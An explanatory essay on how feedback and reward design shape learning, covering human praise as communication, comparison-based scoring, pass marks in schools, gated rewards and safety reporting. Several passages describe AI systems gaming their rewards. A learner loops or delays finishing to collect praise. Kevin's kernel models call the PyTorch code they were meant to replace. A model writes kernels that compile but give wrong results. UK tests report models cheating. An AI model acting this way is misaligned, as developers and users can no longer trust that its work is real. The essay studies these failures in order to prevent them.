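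The proofs require consistent feedback, and they guarantee only that learning reaches a local optimum or a saddle point, where small changes no longer help. The result for policy feedback also assumes that training ends close to the best policy for collecting ones, but a local optimum may not be close to it. The proof also sums the ones over an attempt that never ends. If reaching the goal ends the attempt, the learner may earn more by delaying. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, four right steps to the goal earn 3.44, while alternating forever between a right step and a wrong step back earns 5.26.

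E-COACH's long memory also makes a trainer's outdated expectations more harmful. If the trainer underestimates the learner in one situation and praises whatever it does there, E-COACH will also reinforce the earlier actions that led to that situation.

The original COACH doesn't discount by elapsed time, so it behaves as if the discount factor γ were 1. In an example from Shah and colleagues, going left earns 4 points and then 10, while going right earns 10 immediately. Going right is better if γ is below 0.6, but COACH would still learn to go left.

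They also compared three algorithms on a simulated grid. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, treats feedback as reward.

| Feedback | E-COACH | Q-learning | TAMER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Proof; worked | Proof; worked | Did badly, because it ignores later rewards |
| Right or wrong | Proof, with the conditions above; worked | Proof; worked | Worked |
| Advantage | Proof; worked | No proof, but worked | Had difficulty, though it has done well in other tests |

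A mismatch between feedback and algorithm therefore doesn't always prevent learning, at least when the feedback follows a formula exactly, but real people give less consistent feedback.

### When the algorithm adds up the praise

If feedback is advantage-like, meaning that it compares behavior with what the learner usually does, and the algorithm maximizes total feedback, the learner has less to gain as it improves and may gain by relapsing. Suppose a trainer gives +1 for a good day when good days are unusual, but only +0.1 once they are routine. A bad day gets −2, but the trainer is then relieved and gives +1 for each of the next three good days. Over four days, steady work earns 0.4 points, while a relapse and recovery earn 1. If the bad day got −3 instead, the relapse and recovery would earn 0, less than steady work.

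In the experiment with the virtual dog, the same step scored 28 points more after a bad history than after two detours. That alone doesn't show that the dog would gain from relapsing, because the bad steps themselves would lose points.

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues tested whether people's feedback suits a learner that maximizes it. A virtual dog had to follow a path to a house and stay out of the garden. In one experiment, 39 people each scored 24 isolated steps, from −1 for a shock to +1 for treats. With the scores 36 of them gave, a dog could have gained net reward by walking in circles, even by their own judgments of which mixtures of praise and punishment a dog would like. A six-step loop along the path and back through the garden earned an average of +1.20.

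This might not matter if people stopped praising steps the dog had mastered. In another experiment, 41 people trained a dog that improved on a fixed schedule and then performed perfectly for seven days. Their praise faded, and by the next day the same loop earned only +0.19, which was not significantly above zero. But correct steps along the path still earned about 0.43, close to the 0.5 that stood for spoken praise. The advantage of those steps would have been near zero by then, so human praise fades much more slowly than advantage.

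Finally, 540 people trained virtual dogs or a virtual child that actually learned from the feedback. People managed to teach the whole task to learners that treated each score as a sign of which action the trainer wanted. Learners that maximized their total score learned to stay on the path but often failed to go into the house, because walking back and forth earned more praise. The trainers did not respond by praising the intermediate steps less. Algorithms that were better at maximizing reward tended to be harder to train.

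Ho and colleagues conclude that people use reward and punishment mainly to communicate which behavior is right. Similarly, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) report in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* that people expect harmless punishment to work as well as punishment that hurts, as long as it sends a message. Praise used as communication is closest to Shah and colleagues' policy feedback. But in Ho and colleagues' first experiment, 16 of the 39 people gave feedback that fitted a different pattern, approving of any step onto the path, even a step backward.

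An AI assistant could have the same incentive to delay finishing a long job if users approve each helpful step and the algorithm adds up the approvals. To avoid this, the overseer could reward only the finished job or treat each approval as a judgment of that step alone.

### When the algorithm reads points as advantage

The opposite mismatch occurs when a person scores absolute quality and the algorithm treats the score as an advantage. On a scale from 1 to 10, every score is positive, so the algorithm reinforces whatever the learner does, including poor work.

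As shown earlier, raw scores still move the learner in the right direction on average, but an early update can move it far in the wrong direction. In the earlier example, the learner chooses between actions worth 8 and 9, starting at even odds. If it happens to try the 8 first and takes a full-sized step, its probability of choosing the 9 falls from 50% to under 2%, and it may take a long time to learn that the 9 is better. If the overseer first subtracts 8.5 from the score, trying the 8 instead raises the probability of choosing the 9 to 56%. Smaller steps also reduce the danger, but they slow learning.

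An algorithm that credits each score only to the latest action can also learn the wrong behavior from scores for immediate results. Suppose one action earns 3 points now and nothing later, while another earns 1 now and 5 on the next step. The algorithm will learn to choose the first, although the second earns twice as much in total. E-COACH avoids this by passing later scores back to earlier actions.

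### Comparisons have no zero

People who judge language models usually compare two answers instead of scoring each one. In their survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) treat such preferences as a separate kind of guidance from feedback on individual decisions. Developers usually convert preferences into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B as

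P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(g(A) − g(B)))

where g is the score that the system learns. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, people should choose A 73% of the time. If the scores are 102 and 101, or −50 and −51, the prediction is still 73%. Comparisons within one prompt therefore determine the differences between answers but not the zero point, and two excellent answers can produce the same data as two terrible ones.

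The unknown constant in each score does no harm in group-relative training, because subtracting the group average removes it. It matters if the overseer compares scores from different prompts or releases only answers that score above zero. A trained reward model will produce a number in these cases, but nothing in the training comparisons makes that number meaningful.

### Summed reward or regret

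When people compare parts of longer tasks, the algorithm also needs an assumption about what they are judging. The usual one is that they prefer the part with the larger sum of rewards, which researchers call its partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, argue that people more often judge by regret, meaning how far the decisions fell short of the best possible ones:

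regret = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s,a)]

The stars mean that the values assume the best policy is followed from then on. In one of their examples, two vehicles each lose a point per step for two steps, so both have a summed reward of −2. One follows the best route and has a regret of 0. The other has a regret of 4, because it has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. People should choose each vehicle half the time if they judge by summed reward, but the first vehicle 98% of the time if they judge by regret.

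The two views also differ about luck. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) points out that winning a lottery is better than losing it, even though buying the ticket was a bad decision.

The negative of regret is the optimal advantage. It compares an action with the best policy instead of the learner's current one, which COACH uses, so it does not change as the learner improves. If three actions are worth 2, 5 and 9, their optimal advantages are always −7, −4 and 0. So a rater who judges by regret holds the learner to a fixed standard, even though the scores look like comparisons.

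Knox and colleagues examine the case where people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes they judge by summed reward. The algorithm then learns the optimal advantage and wrongly treats it as a reward. This error does no harm if the algorithm has learned the function exactly. The best action in every situation scores 0 and all others score less, so only choosing the best action every time gives the highest possible total, 0. Learning is even easier, because this is the ideal case of reward shaping described earlier.

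If people only compare excerpts of equal length, their comparisons don't determine where zero is on the scoring scale, and the wrong zero can favor bad behavior in a learner that maximizes its total score. Suppose a right step should score 0 and a wrong one −1. The comparisons fit just as well if every step scores 0.6 more. Alternating between a right step and a wrong one then earns 0.2 points per pair, so the learner has a reason never to finish. The comparisons also fit if every step scores 0.6 less. Three right steps to the goal then score −1.8 in total, while giving up immediately with one wrong step scores −1.6, so the learner has a reason to give up.

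Knox and colleagues found this pattern in 1,080 simulated runs with artificial preferences. They compared two uses of the learned function: maximizing its total, and choosing the highest-scoring action at each step, which doesn't change if the same constant is added to every score. The results differed in 75 runs. In 73 of those, the better method was the one they had predicted from whether the learner could gain by going around a loop. To fix this, they suggest following the end of a task with steps that always score zero. In their tests, this moved the best action's score closer to zero but did not hold it there.

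For two complete answers to the same prompt, summed reward and regret usually predict the same preference, because both answers start from that prompt and nothing follows them. The difference matters for conversations and for agents that work in many steps. Knox and colleagues observe that developers trained chatbots to maximize the score of each reply separately, as if the conversation ended there. This is hard to justify if the score measures immediate reward, but correct if it measures optimal advantage, which already takes later turns into account.

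### Tests of what raters do

In a 2022 study, Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted human preferences better than summed reward did. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then tested whether raters can learn to judge by one or the other. Their participants learned the rules and scoring of a simple delivery game, then compared pairs of routes.

| What the researchers changed | People per group | Shift toward summed reward | Shift toward regret |
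|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each route's summed reward or regret | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught raters to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught it in one game, then tested in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changed only the question | 9 | Small | Smaller, not significant |

In the second game, untrained raters followed regret more closely than trained raters followed summed reward. This supports the view that judging decisions comes more naturally than adding up points. But calculating regret explicitly is tiring, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that fatigue is why the training didn't carry over.

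The evidence on wording is weak. The significance tests treat each judgment as independent, but only nine people in each group made all the judgments, so the p-values are probably too low. Wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with random events, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider the points earned and where the vehicle ended up, including the effects of luck, but the significant shift was toward regret, which leaves luck out.

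Raters who follow the rule that a learning algorithm assumes don't always give it more useful feedback. After people learned to judge by summed reward, their answers fit that rule better, but the reward functions learned from those answers performed poorly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to such comparisons containing little information about the underlying rewards.

Regret is also an incomplete account of human preferences. It is calculated as if the agent will act perfectly afterwards, but *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which people's beliefs about an agent's abilities affected their preferences. Suppose a shortcut is worth 10 points without a mistake and −20 with one, while a safe route is worth 6. A rater who expects perfection will choose the shortcut. If the agent makes a mistake 30% of the time, the shortcut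 is worth only 1 point on average, and training on the rater's preference teaches the agent to take the worse route.

More recent proposals try to describe how raters look ahead. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people judge an unfinished answer by imagining how it will continue, so a preference can reverse if they expect the continuation to go badly. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a model between summed reward and regret that accounts for future consequences but requires raters to know less about how the task works than regret does.

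### Instructing and checking raters

An overseer should work out what the algorithm needs before writing the question. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the first two wordings below. The other two are natural extensions that an overseer would have to test.

| Question | What it asks for | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" | Summed reward | Add up the rewards over the whole task |
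| "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Regret | Choose the highest-scoring action at each step |
| Was this step better or worse than the learner's usual? | Advantage | COACH or E-COACH |
| Is this the step you would want here? | Right or wrong | Treat as a signal of the correct action; don't add up |

Instructions should also specify whether raters should assume that the learner will act perfectly from then on or make its usual mistakes. Raters who have to predict mistakes need to see some of the learner's ordinary work first.

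The overseer can then check which kind of feedback people give by repeating the design of the virtual dog experiment. The overseer would randomly assign raters to see the same step after either good or bad earlier work, to test whether their expectations affect their scores. If the scores differ by as much as they did in that experiment, roughly a dozen raters per group should usually be enough to detect the difference. An effect half as large would take more than 40 per group. Random assignment also avoids the mistake of the flight instructors, who confused luck with the effects of their feedback.

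Another check is to add up the scores for a sequence that ends where it began, such as breaking a program and repairing it. If the total is positive, an algorithm that maximizes these scores could learn to repeat the sequence. When raters compare pairs of excerpts, the overseer can include pairs that earned the same number of points but left the learner in different positions. Raters who choose between them at random are probably judging by summed reward, while those who prefer the better position are looking ahead. Pairs in which a bad decision turned out well by luck can show whether raters judge decisions or results.

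An overseer who wants to measure improvement should be careful about asking people to rate it directly. In one of Ho and colleagues' experiments, people's ratings of the dog's current ability correlated with its true ability at 0.95 on average, but their ratings of its daily improvement correlated with its true improvement at only 0.44. The overseer could instead ask for a rating of ability each day and subtract the previous day's rating, although the difference would contain the errors of both.

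None of these checks supplies the missing zero point, so if the overseer needs to know whether the better of two answers is good enough to use, raters have to judge that separately.

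## Setting an absolute standard

Choosing the better of two answers doesn't show whether either is good enough to use, and neither does any score that only compares a model's attempts with one another. Suppose a model's four attempts at a task deserve 1, 2, 2 and 3 points out of 10. The average is 2, so the best attempt has an advantage of +1 and training makes it more likely. Four attempts that deserve 7, 8, 8 and 9 would have the same advantages.

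During training, the overseer often wants to reinforce the least bad attempt. A weak model has to start from what it can do, and by the earlier proof, subtracting the average does not change which behavior is best. If the model ever tries something worth 9, that attempt will get a much larger advantage than the one worth 3 did. Reinforcing the least bad attempt does harm when it scored highest for a reason that leads away from good behavior, or when someone takes a positive advantage to mean the behavior is acceptable.

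Penalizing every attempt below a pass mark doesn't help when all of them fail. With a pass mark of 7 and a penalty of 5 points, the four scores become −4, −3, −3 and −2. The advantages stay the same because the average also drops by 5 points. Subtracting the pass mark instead of the average makes all four advantages negative, but as with the frozen reference model, that doesn't teach the model any better behavior.

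### When only cheating earns a reward

In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained models to write CUDA kernels, small programs that run calculations on graphics processors. Each task came with a working version in PyTorch, a standard machine learning library, and the model had to write a faster replacement. An incorrect kernel scored 0, and a correct one scored 0.3 plus its speed relative to the PyTorch version, so a correct kernel running at half that version's speed scored 0.8.

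In early experiments, a model with 7 billion parameters often cheated by calling the PyTorch code it was supposed to replace. The results were correct because the original code produced them. Such a program runs at about the original speed, so its reward is about 1.3. The table shows its advantage in a group of sixteen attempts, the size Baronio and colleagues used when the model had one try at each kernel.

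| Other fifteen attempts | Advantage of the cheating program | After dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| All fail honestly | +1.22 | +3.87 |
| Seven honest kernels also score 1.3, eight fail | +0.65 | +1.00 |

The push toward cheating is almost four times as strong when no honest attempt succeeds. Division also removes the effect of the score's size. If the cheating program had earned only 0.1 and the others nothing, its final advantage would still have been +3.87.

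Baronio and colleagues believe this is what happened. They write that the cheating kernels were "likely" the only ones with a positive reward, but they give no count. The original fault was in the score, not the comparison. The score gave 1.3 to a program that deserved nothing, and raw scores would have reinforced that program too. Dividing by the standard deviation increased the mistake's effect just when the model had nothing better to learn from.

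Baronio and colleagues first switched to a more capable model with 32 billion parameters, which could write some correct kernels but found another shortcut. When a task called for merging several operations into one kernel, the model merged the easy ones and left the computationally demanding ones in PyTorch. The researchers then gave a score of 0 to any answer that used PyTorch's functional operators. Under a rule like this, if every attempt in a group cheats, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing from them, which is better than learning to cheat.

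### Why a pass mark distorts effort

Fixed standards have their own problems, and the best-known one is that a single pass mark makes some improvements worth far more than others. Macartney, McMillan and Petronijevic (2015), in *Incentive Design in Education*, describe the incentive with a simple model. A teacher earns a bonus b if a pupil's score reaches a target. The score is the sum of the pupil's starting point θ, the teacher's effort e and some luck. An extra unit of effort is then worth

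b × h(θ + e − target)

where h gives how likely luck is to make up exactly that gap. If small amounts of luck are the most common, effort is worth the most for a pupil who is expected to land on the target. If the teacher instead earns b for every point, an extra unit of effort is worth b for any pupil.

Suppose the pass mark is 70 and luck shifts scores with a standard deviation of 10 points. One more point of learning raises the chance of passing by 4.0 percentage points for a pupil expected to score 70, 0.6 for one expected to score 50, and 0.5 for one expected to score 90.

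Teachers in Chicago seem to have responded to this incentive. Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, studied the introduction of No Child Left Behind in 2002 and of similar district reforms in 1996. Both reforms raised reading and mathematics scores among middle-scoring pupils, but not among the weakest. The proficiency requirement also differed between grades and years, and the results suggest that teachers shifted their attention toward pupils near whatever standard was in force, which a general preference for teaching average pupils would not explain. Researchers call this pattern educational triage.

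### Who gained in North Carolina

Growth and status rules can be compared directly in North Carolina, because the state already paid bonuses for growth when No Child Left Behind added proficiency targets in 2002–03. Ladd and Lauen (2009), in *Status versus Growth*, used about 4.5 million yearly results in each subject to study schools that had missed either the growth target or the proficiency target, but not both. They assumed that missing a target gave a school a reason to change what it did the next year.

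The table shows how pupils at these schools did compared with schoolmates who had been just above the pass mark, in standard deviations.

| Pupil's score the year before | Status target missed: mathematics | Status target missed: reading | Growth target missed: mathematics | Growth target missed: reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1.5 SD below the pass mark | +0.474 | +0.165 | +0.063 | No clear effect |
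| 0.5 to 1 SD below | +0.087 | +0.085 | +0.039 | No clear effect |
| More than 1.5 SD above | −0.010 | −0.046 | +0.038 | +0.025 |

Pressure to raise status helped the weakest pupils most, whereas triage would have neglected them. Ladd and Lauen suggest that North Carolina's pass mark was within reach of almost every pupil, since only about a fifth were below it. The strongest pupils lost ground under the status rule, especially in reading, but gained under the growth rule. The reading losses were small but widespread. Over the whole period, the top group supplied about 27% of reading results and the bottom group only 2%. Ladd and Lauen conclude that if every pupil counts equally, status pressure had a negative net effect on reading.

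These figures show who gained relative to whom, and Ladd and Lauen make no claim about whether either rule raised scores overall. The gains of the weakest readers are also uncertain. When they compared pupils with others who had the same earlier score, which guards against regression to the mean, the reading gain under status pressure shrank to 0.008 and was no longer significant, though the mathematics gain remained large.

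Macartney and colleagues studied the same state and did find a concentration near the pass mark. They predicted each pupil's score from data that predated No Child Left Behind, then compared the predictions with the actual scores. The difference was about the same for all pupils before the law, but afterwards it was largest for those close to passing. The two studies may disagree because Macartney and colleagues' method covers all schools before and after the law, while Ladd and Lauen's depends on which schools had just missed a target.

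Macartney and colleagues also used their estimates to simulate each rule separately. North Carolina's growth targets raised average scores 75% more than its fixed targets did, but left scores 20% more spread out. Fixed targets did especially well in schools with many weak pupils. A designer who cares most about the weakest results therefore has some reason to prefer a fixed target, even if it produces less improvement on average.

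### Several thresholds or a continuous score

Adding thresholds spreads the incentive more evenly across pupils, as it seems to have done in Tanzania. In the earlier example, with pass marks at 40, 55, 70 and 85, one more point of learning adds 0.065 to the expected number of thresholds passed for a pupil expected to score 50, and 0.066 for a pupil expected to score 70. With only the mark at 70, the extra point was worth almost seven times as much for the second pupil as for the first.

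A continuous score rewards each point equally anywhere on the scale. But when a school is scored this way, gains by strong pupils can offset failures among weak ones. Averaging over an AI system's behavior has the same weakness, since many slightly better answers can offset a few dangerous ones.

A pass/fail reward concentrates a reinforcement learner's training on tasks that the model sometimes passes, even though no teacher is deciding whom to help. Baronio and colleagues saw progress stall after about 50 training steps. They attribute this partly to giving a score of 0 to kernels that needed only one small correction to work. They had tried giving partial credit to kernels that compiled or ran, but the model learned to write kernels that compiled and gave wrong results. An intermediate threshold is a poor target if the model can reach it without getting closer to the goal.

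What worked better was letting the model revise each kernel over four turns. Each turn earned its own score plus the later scores, discounted by a factor of 0.4 per turn. Suppose the three kernels in a sequence score 0, 0.8 and 1.6. The first turn earns

0 + 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.4² × 1.6 = 0.58

so the model gets credit for a failed kernel only to the extent that working ones follow. The rule adds later scores without subtracting the earlier one, so the model gains nothing by spoiling its first try. In a test on 100 new tasks, with sixteen sequences of eight turns for each, models trained with one turn and with four both found a correct kernel for 82% of tasks. The best kernels averaged 1.10 times PyTorch's speed after multi-turn training, compared with 0.85 after single-turn training.

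### Four ways to combine improvement with a standard

Suppose a developer wants harmful actions to make up no more than 1% of a model's actions. Model X has cut its rate from 8% to 4% since the last release, while model Y has stayed at 0.8%. X still takes harmful actions five times as often as Y, yet a reward for improvement gives X all the credit. Even if Y stopped taking harmful actions entirely, it would earn less than X, because its rate can fall by only 0.8 percentage points.

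| Way of combining | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Report both separately | 4%, halved | 0.8%, unchanged |
| Growth toward the standard, with three releases to reach it | On track (8%, 4%, 2%, 1%) | Already meets it |
| Minimum first, then credit for improvement | Fails | Passes, with no extra credit |
| Weighted sum: half the percentage of harmless actions plus half the percentage reduction in harm | 73 | 49.6 |

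The weighted sum gives a higher score to the model that does five times as much harm. Changing the weights would change this ranking, but as long as improvement carries much weight, a large enough improvement can make up for a bad result.

In *Using Value Tables to Explicitly Value Student Growth*, written for the Center for Assessment, Hill, Gong and colleagues (2005) raise a related objection to combined scores. A school with high status and low progress can get the same total as one with low status and high progress. The public doesn't regard those schools as equivalent, so the system loses credibility. They recommend reporting the two scores separately. If a single verdict is needed, they would usually require an acceptable score on one measure or on both. Requiring only one is not enough for a safety standard, because X would pass on its improvement alone.

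They also complain that comparisons with other schools never specify how much growth is enough. Measuring growth toward a standard solves this, and they describe two systems that calculate the required growth for each pupil. A third grader who is 15 points below proficient and has three years to catch up needs to close the gap by 5 points a year, so closing it by 4 points counts as 0.8 of the target. This measure works well for planning and for deciding where to train next. It is a poor basis for releasing a model, since X is exactly on schedule and still does harm in one action out of 25.

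The starting level can also distort such schemes. Hill and colleagues describe a points table that they first considered with one state, which had five performance levels. A pupil who stayed at the same level, whether the lowest or the highest, earned 100 points, with 50 more for each level gained and 50 fewer for each level lost. When they applied the table to past results, pupils who started at the lowest level averaged 120.5 points, partly because they could rise but not fall. A school could have scored well simply by enrolling such pupils. In a simpler example with four levels, Hill and colleagues give no points for staying at the bottom, 50 for staying at the next level and 100 for staying at proficient, so the points reflect status as well as movement.

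### Rewards behind a correctness gate

A minimum can also be part of the training reward. The kernel score, for example, rewards speed only if the kernel is correct. Without that condition, an empty program would get a huge reward for finishing instantly.

Verma's July 2026 guide to post-training describes what happened without such a condition to a 4-billion-parameter model that answered questions by searching a collection of texts. Its reward was a weighted sum of five parts. The main one was F1, which measures from 0 to 1 how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct answer. The others were a bonus for answers that the retrieved texts supported and penalties for searching too much, repeating searches and writing malformed search commands.

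At step 500 of training, the model gave exactly the right answer to 26.8% of test questions on average. By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50, the model was searching sparingly, and about 88% of its answers passed the check for support, but exact answers had fallen to 19.9%. Training collapsed at about step 1,302. Verma suspected that the limit on answer length caused this and doubled it, but the run collapsed again at step 1,416.

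A weighted sum allows this because each part pays out regardless of the others. Suppose support from the texts is worth up to 0.5 points. A well-supported wrong answer earns 0.5, while an unsupported answer with an F1 of 0.4 earns 0.4, so training favors the wrong one. Verma's remedy multiplies the four extra parts by a gate that depends on correctness:

reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × extras, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

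The gate is 0 when F1 is 0, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5, and 0.73 when the answer is fully correct. The well-supported wrong answer now scores 0, the partly correct one still scores 0.4, and a correct answer with full support scores 1.37.

Verma prefers this smooth gate to a strict one that opens only for correct answers, partly because it keeps the reward differentiable. The standard update doesn't need this, since it uses the reward's value and never its derivative. The practical benefit of the smooth gate is that a nearly correct answer with good support gets a slightly higher reward than a nearly correct guess.

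The evidence for the gate is encouraging but limited. In a later comparison, a run without the gate performed worse than the gated run but did not collapse. A run rewarded for F1 alone collapsed at about step 600, after the model began making many useless searches. This suggests that the gate improved what the model learned, while other parts of the design helped keep training stable. Verma warns that the gate stays closed if the model almost never gets anything right. In that case, the overseer has to begin with worked examples, partial credit or easier tasks.

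In Verma's formula, the gate multiplies the penalties as well as the bonus, so a completely wrong answer receives no extra penalty even after fifty pointless searches. If an overseer put a penalty for deleting files behind the same gate, deletions would go unpenalized whenever the task failed. Penalties for harm therefore belong outside the gate. Large penalties inside it can also give the model an incentive to fail, because a correct answer scores lower than a completely wrong one if the extras add up to less than about −1.37.

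### Judging a finished model

Developers often describe a new model's safety by comparing it with an older one. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that the model produced unintended outcomes, such as deleting data or sharing a dashboard too broadly, 89% less often than GPT-5.6 Sol and 74.7% less often than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

Such comparisons show whether a change improved the model on a particular test, and they help customers choose between two models. By themselves, they don't show how often the problem still occurs. An 89% reduction could mean a fall from 10% to 1.1% or from 60% to 6.6%.

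The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports absolute cheating rates from the UK's AI Security Institute, which counted any banned or out-of-scope shortcut in its cybersecurity tests as cheating. Across 475 runs each, GPT-5.4 cheated 14.1% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 12.6% and Claude 4.7 Opus 9.1%.

But an absolute rate depends on the test. A model may cheat more often on tasks that offer more opportunities to cheat, so a lower rate on a different test is not evidence of progress. The 95% interval for Sol's rate runs from about 10% to 16%, so its lead over GPT-5.4 may be due to chance.

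An incident rate can also be low because the tester missed some incidents. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model was significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions. It also acknowledged findings that may make the model harder to monitor through its written reasoning, and called for auditing methods that don't depend on reading that reasoning.

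Whether a failure rate of 0.8% is low enough depends on how many tasks the model performs and how much damage each failure does. At a million tasks a day, it means 8,000 daily failures. That might be tolerable if the failures are badly formatted reports that someone will check, but not if they are deleted databases. The developer should therefore set a separate limit for each kind of harm before seeing the results, so that a large improvement over the last model doesn't become a reason to relax it.

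Very strict limits are hard to verify by testing. If a model completes n independent test runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence, so a perfect record over 475 runs is compatible with a rate of 0.6%. If the developer can accept ten deleted databases a day in a million tasks, the limit is 1 in 100,000. Showing that the model meets it would take about 300,000 runs without a deletion, on tasks like those users will set. A developer who can't run that many tests can require human approval before the model deletes anything. In its test of unintended outcomes, OpenAI found that extra confirmation and automated review further improved GPT-6 Astra's results.
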